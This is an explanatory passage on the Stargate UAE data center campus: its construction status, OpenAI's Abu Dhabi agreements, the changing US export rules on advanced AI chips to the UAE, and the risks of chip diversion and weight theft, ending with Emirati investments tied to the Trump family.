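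Epoch AI projected that both buildings would be operational on December 1, but it inferred this from old evidence. Its latest satellite image, taken on November 16, 2025, before the war, shows the two buildings partly finished. Epoch AI compared them with a similar data center in Ajman, another of the emirates, which was more than a year late and due in December 2026. The Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind Ajman's but were going up faster, so Epoch AI expected both projects to finish at about the same time.

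There is some evidence that work continued during the war. Just Security noted that satellite imagery from 2026 suggested progress, although the war had almost certainly slowed it. In September, people familiar with the project said that state-backed companies had kept building after taking steps to protect workers, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah.

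Even so, a December opening would be fast. Land clearing began in June 2025, and at the UAE's prewar average of 22 months, the project would take until April 2027. The site also needs chips, and only a "first batch" of undisclosed size had reached G42 before the July rule. An opening at the end of 2026 could therefore involve much less than 200 MW of working hardware.

Epoch AI's median estimate for the full 1 GW, including the remaining 800 MW, is January 2028. This assumes that eight more buildings follow soon after the first two, but Epoch AI had seen no clear evidence of those buildings at the time.

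### The November 2026 agreements

OpenAI's business in Abu Dhabi has moved faster than the construction. On November 2, 2026, Altman met the crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, who then watched OpenAI and Abu Dhabi organizations sign four agreements. All four concern the use of OpenAI's models rather than new data centers, according to the state news agency's account in Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026).

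The government agreement covers software that helps officials check applications for permits and certificates against the rules. A pilot is already running for food imports. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* that officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to the rule behind it.

G42's subsidiary Inception42 is a party to the other three agreements. With OpenAI, it will bring AI into the operations of the state oil company ADNOC and help the sovereign investor Mubadala analyze investments and risks. The fourth agreement runs for five years and covers the wider use of OpenAI's models in government, business and education. G42 is therefore helping to sell OpenAI's products as well as building its data center, so OpenAI cannot easily treat the construction project as a separate deal and leave it.

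The food-import pilot runs on chips in data centers inside the UAE, and ADNOC will also use local computing. OpenAI therefore has working capacity in the country, but the official account doesn't name the data centers, so the pilot doesn't show that Stargate UAE has opened.

OpenAI may also be looking for money in the region. According to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing whether to join a possible financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Unlike the investment the UAE promised in May 2025, this money would go to OpenAI itself and not directly into American data centers, though some of it could still end up there through leases such as the one in Pike County.

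## Why were chip exports to the UAE disputed, and how did the rules change?

Stargate UAE depends on American chips. Until July 2026, any sale of advanced AI chips to the UAE required an export license, meaning the US government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular buyer abroad. Officials in Washington disagreed about how freely to grant these licenses because the UAE is an American military partner that also has ties to China.

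### From a cap to 500,000 chips a year

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to settle the question with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of limits on chip exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, set out the rule in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule also placed a new control on the weights of some advanced closed models. Eighteen countries could buy chips without limit, according to MEED's *AI chip restriction may slow down GCC data centre boom*. The Gulf states would presumably fall into a middle tier, with a cap of about 50,000 chips each for 2025 to 2027. Individual companies could get more if they met American requirements.

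The rule never took effect in practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies were due to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS also promised a replacement, but fourteen months later Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer planned one, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

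BIS made its announcement just before Trump visited the Gulf. During the trip, Reuters cited unnamed sources in reporting a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers there. One year's imports would have been ten times the Diffusion Rule's three-year cap. Older Biden-era rules still required a license for every sale.

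Those licenses came slowly. The first reported approvals, in October 2025, were for American companies operating in the UAE and left out G42. In November, Commerce authorized 35,000 Blackwell processors for G42, about a third of the 100,000 a year the company had sought. Commerce reportedly approved sales only after pressing the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges, and it attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Just Security.

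Much of the caution came from G42's history, including its use of equipment from Huawei, the Chinese technology group that Washington treats as a security threat. In late 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both sides. The chairman of the House committee on China still asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42 in January 2024. Three months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company and took a board seat, under an agreement that included security commitments.

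G42 could not settle American doubts about the UAE's own relations with China by replacing its equipment. While the licenses were pending, members of Congress repeated warnings from US intelligence agencies about those relations. Because the UAE's national security adviser controls G42, officials had reason to assess the risks from the company and the state together.

### What the July 2026 rule allows

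On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the export category that includes longstanding American allies in Europe and Asia. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the rule published in the Federal Register, also removed the UAE from two groups of countries that face export restrictions because of concerns about missiles and chemical and biological weapons.

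By itself, this move would have ended the license requirement for the most advanced chips, because BIS had been enforcing it only for certain restricted country groups and for companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS therefore wrote special terms for the UAE, under which a chip shipment still needs a license unless the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list.

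| Buyer in the UAE | License for advanced chips? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Excludes state-owned corporations, contractors and grantees |
| G42 and Core42 | No | Approval expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | No expiry date |
| MGX | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favorably |
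| Other companies | Yes | May ask BIS to add them to the list |

The list includes every company Stargate UAE needs. G42 probably owns the chips, and OpenAI (listed under its legal name, OpenAI Group PBC) and Oracle will operate the cluster. Nvidia can therefore supply the cluster without a license as long as no unlisted company is an end user. The rule does not limit the number of chips.

ADNOC and Mubadala, which made agreements with OpenAI in November, were not on the July list. They also don't count as government agencies, because they are state-owned companies. They could use AI models running on a listed company's hardware, but would need a license or their own listing to receive chips.

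G42's position is less secure than OpenAI's. BIS approved G42 and its cloud company, Core42, on the condition that they become "U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. If they don't, they must apply to stay on the list. The list itself is stricter, as both approvals expire on that date unless BIS gives notice. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, but Morgan Lewis pointed out that BIS did not define a US company. The condition could mean moving the headquarters, selling a majority of the shares or giving up control, and Sheikh Tahnoon might accept some of these and refuse others.

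Just Security described the new terms as "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42. That fairly describes how many chips they can buy for now, but not the access of the country as a whole. Private Emirati companies still need a license, and even listed buyers must obey Part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts dangerous uses and users. Morgan Lewis concluded that the rule does not generally loosen controls on chip exports to the country.

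But BIS can widen access quickly. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide on a request to join the list, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The text gives no role to the Defense Department, which normally helps review export licenses.

### Could the chips end up in China?

Diversion is the movement of controlled chips from an approved buyer to a forbidden one. It is an obvious concern in the UAE because so much trade passes through the country's ports and free zones. BIS acknowledged the problem in the July rule, writing that it keeps an export control officer in the country and works with Emirati authorities to stop illicit buyers from exploiting the UAE's new status.

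David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, argued in June 2025 that critics exaggerated the danger. He said advanced chips come in two-ton server racks about eight feet tall, so an inspector can easily check that they are still in place. This is a good argument for a campus like Stargate UAE, where thousands of racks stand in a few known buildings, but it is less convincing for small resellers, who can split up a shipment before it reaches any data center.

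To count racks, inspectors also need access and accurate delivery records. The 2025 licenses came with reporting requirements, but Just Security found that listed companies can now buy chips without the security conditions placed on those earlier shipments. An American license therefore no longer guarantees inspectors access, though they may still get it through private agreements or Emirati law.

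In November 2026 BIS identified Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The UAE was not in that group, but this is little evidence that it was safe, because BIS had already written a separate license requirement for it.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

Chinese companies can use chips without smuggling them by renting remote access, which means using the chips over a network without possessing them. American rules long treated remote access differently from a sale. Since November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security has required a license to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even if the company itself is outside China. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates this requirement.

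However, BIS had decided in 2009 that providing cloud computing power was not an export, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore use chips in a foreign data center even if it was barred from buying them.

In the UAE, the restrictions on such customers were conditions of the export licenses. BIS therefore removed them when it ended the license requirement for listed companies in July, according to Just Security. The May 2025 announcement of the campus said the two governments would work together to check customers, but such a promise doesn't give BIS the same power over a data center as a license condition does.

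BIS changed its policy on November 16 with a rule that took effect three days later. The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the center will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes.

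By Nvidia's published specifications, that threshold is about 760 H100 chips or 330 B200s, a tiny part of the roughly 100,000 planned for Stargate UAE's first phase. An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several data centers that function as one system. The rule also applies to chips already installed if the operator later begins serving such customers. Data centers that were already serving them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

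This restores the main limit on remote access in the UAE. BIS didn't single out the UAE in this part of the rule, so the conclusion depends on reading the two rules together. The July rule left Part 744 in force for listed companies, and the new control is in Part 744. G42 and OpenAI can therefore receive chips without a license for their ordinary business, but not for a data center they know will rent large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company.

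The November rule restores only part of what the licenses contained and leaves out the other security and reporting conditions from 2025. Chinese customers can still rent below the threshold, and BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. Enforcement also depends on data centers finding out who owns their customers.

For a little over four months, listed companies in the UAE could receive chips without a comparable limit. Chinese companies probably did not use Stargate UAE in that time, since nobody had confirmed that it was running, but G42 has other data centers.

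The administration presented the November rule as a way to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing controls. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, said the rule closed loopholes China had been "exploiting for years". His statement suggests that concern about remote access extended beyond the administration's opponents.

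### Model weights and OpenAI's own standards

Putting the newest models in Abu Dhabi means storing their weights in buildings that a foreign state's company probably owns. Remote hackers or people with physical access to the machines could try to copy the weights. Just Security argued that the July rule makes the weights harder to protect because the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf.

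OpenAI argues that good engineering and security can manage the risk. In a May 2024 post on secure infrastructure, it proposed keeping model weights encrypted until they reach an authorized chip, isolating sensitive systems from untrusted networks, and auditing data centers against standards written for AI. Encryption would help even if G42 owns the hardware, because a stolen storage drive wouldn't be enough to read the weights. But an operator with long-term access to the machines has more opportunities to get them than an ordinary thief, so audits also matter.

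The public rules don't require any of this. The July rule sets no standard for encryption, staffing or inspections at a listed company's data center. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled some model weights directly, but the November rule removed that classification, as Morrison Foerster noted. OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to guard its weights anyway, but a theft would harm the United States more than it would harm OpenAI, so a private company might accept a risk that the government would not.

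Commerce has not published the 2025 licenses, and American law generally keeps license records confidential. The contracts among OpenAI, Oracle and G42 are also private, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI will keep its newest weights in Abu Dhabi, who can enter the server rooms, or whether American officials can inspect the site without notice. OpenAI may be meeting its 2024 proposals in full, but the public has to rely on the company's own statements.

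OpenAI had asked for stricter export rules than those the UAE received. In its March 2025 submission on the White House's AI Action Plan, it proposed keeping the Diffusion Rule's three tiers, opening the top tier to more countries if they committed to "democratic AI", and tightening controls on countries with a record of letting chips or technology reach China. BIS later judged Emirati companies by American security interests and the companies' compliance record, not by how the UAE government treats its citizens. OpenAI's proposal would at least have required the UAE to make a political commitment, though it's unclear who would have checked it.

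### Would refusal have helped Huawei?

More broadly, the administration argued that the UAE would build data centers with or without American chips. Sacks said that refusing to sell would push friendly countries toward Huawei, and that the United States would win the AI race by making its technology the world's standard. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that export controls had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips faster. Nvidia has an interest in this argument because looser controls give it more customers.

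In June 2025, Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. Huawei therefore couldn't have matched the reported offer of 500,000 of Nvidia's more powerful chips a year. BIS had also warned, on the day it dropped the Diffusion Rule, that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls.

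Sacks' argument is stronger over a longer period. Huawei can increase production, and a country that has built its software and trained its engineers around one supplier's chips will find it expensive to switch. If the UAE expected years of American refusals, it would have had reason to help a Chinese supplier grow. This supports selling chips to the UAE, but it doesn't show that Washington had to drop the security conditions.

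Just Security objected that Washington had lost leverage by giving up control over computing power. The UAE appeared to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. Other countries will want the same terms, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are likely to ask first. Each exception would make it harder for Washington to refuse the next request.

The US government still has some leverage over G42. BIS can let the company's approval lapse in April 2027, and a data center needs new chips every few years to stay competitive. American companies will also run much of the capacity in Abu Dhabi. But the government can't recall chips it has already allowed G42 to buy, so its leverage shrinks with each delivery. OpenAI will also depend more on the campus as it grows, which would give the company its own reasons to oppose a cutoff.

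### Emirati money and the Trump family

While the administration was deciding on these exports, companies linked to the UAE's leadership were doing business with the president's family. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that, four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a firm backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial for $500 million. World Liberty is a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. According to the Journal, $187 million of the first payment went to Trump family entities.

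A second transaction became public in May 2025, the month of the campus announcement. MGX used World Liberty's digital dollar, a token backed by reserves, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The money went to Binance, not the Trump family, but World Liberty can earn interest on the reserves as long as the tokens remain in use.

The White House has denied any conflict of interest, saying that Trump's assets are in a trust that his children manage. Trump said in February 2026 that he hadn't known about the $500 million investment and that his family handled such matters. The trust keeps him out of daily management, but he still has a financial interest if he or his family benefits from the assets.

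Critics infer that the money bought access to chips. The timing is consistent with this, since both the 2025 licenses and the July rule came after the investment, but no public document shows an exchange. G42 waited ten months after the share purchase for its first authorization, which covered far fewer chips than it wanted. The administration also had other reasons to favor the UAE. In the July rule, BIS cited the country's investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States and its help during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

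Just Security wrote only that the family's financial ties "may also have helped". The conflict of interest exists whether or not they did, because Sheikh Tahnoon controls the company that needed the chips, his money went to the president's family, and the president's appointees decided whether the company would get them.
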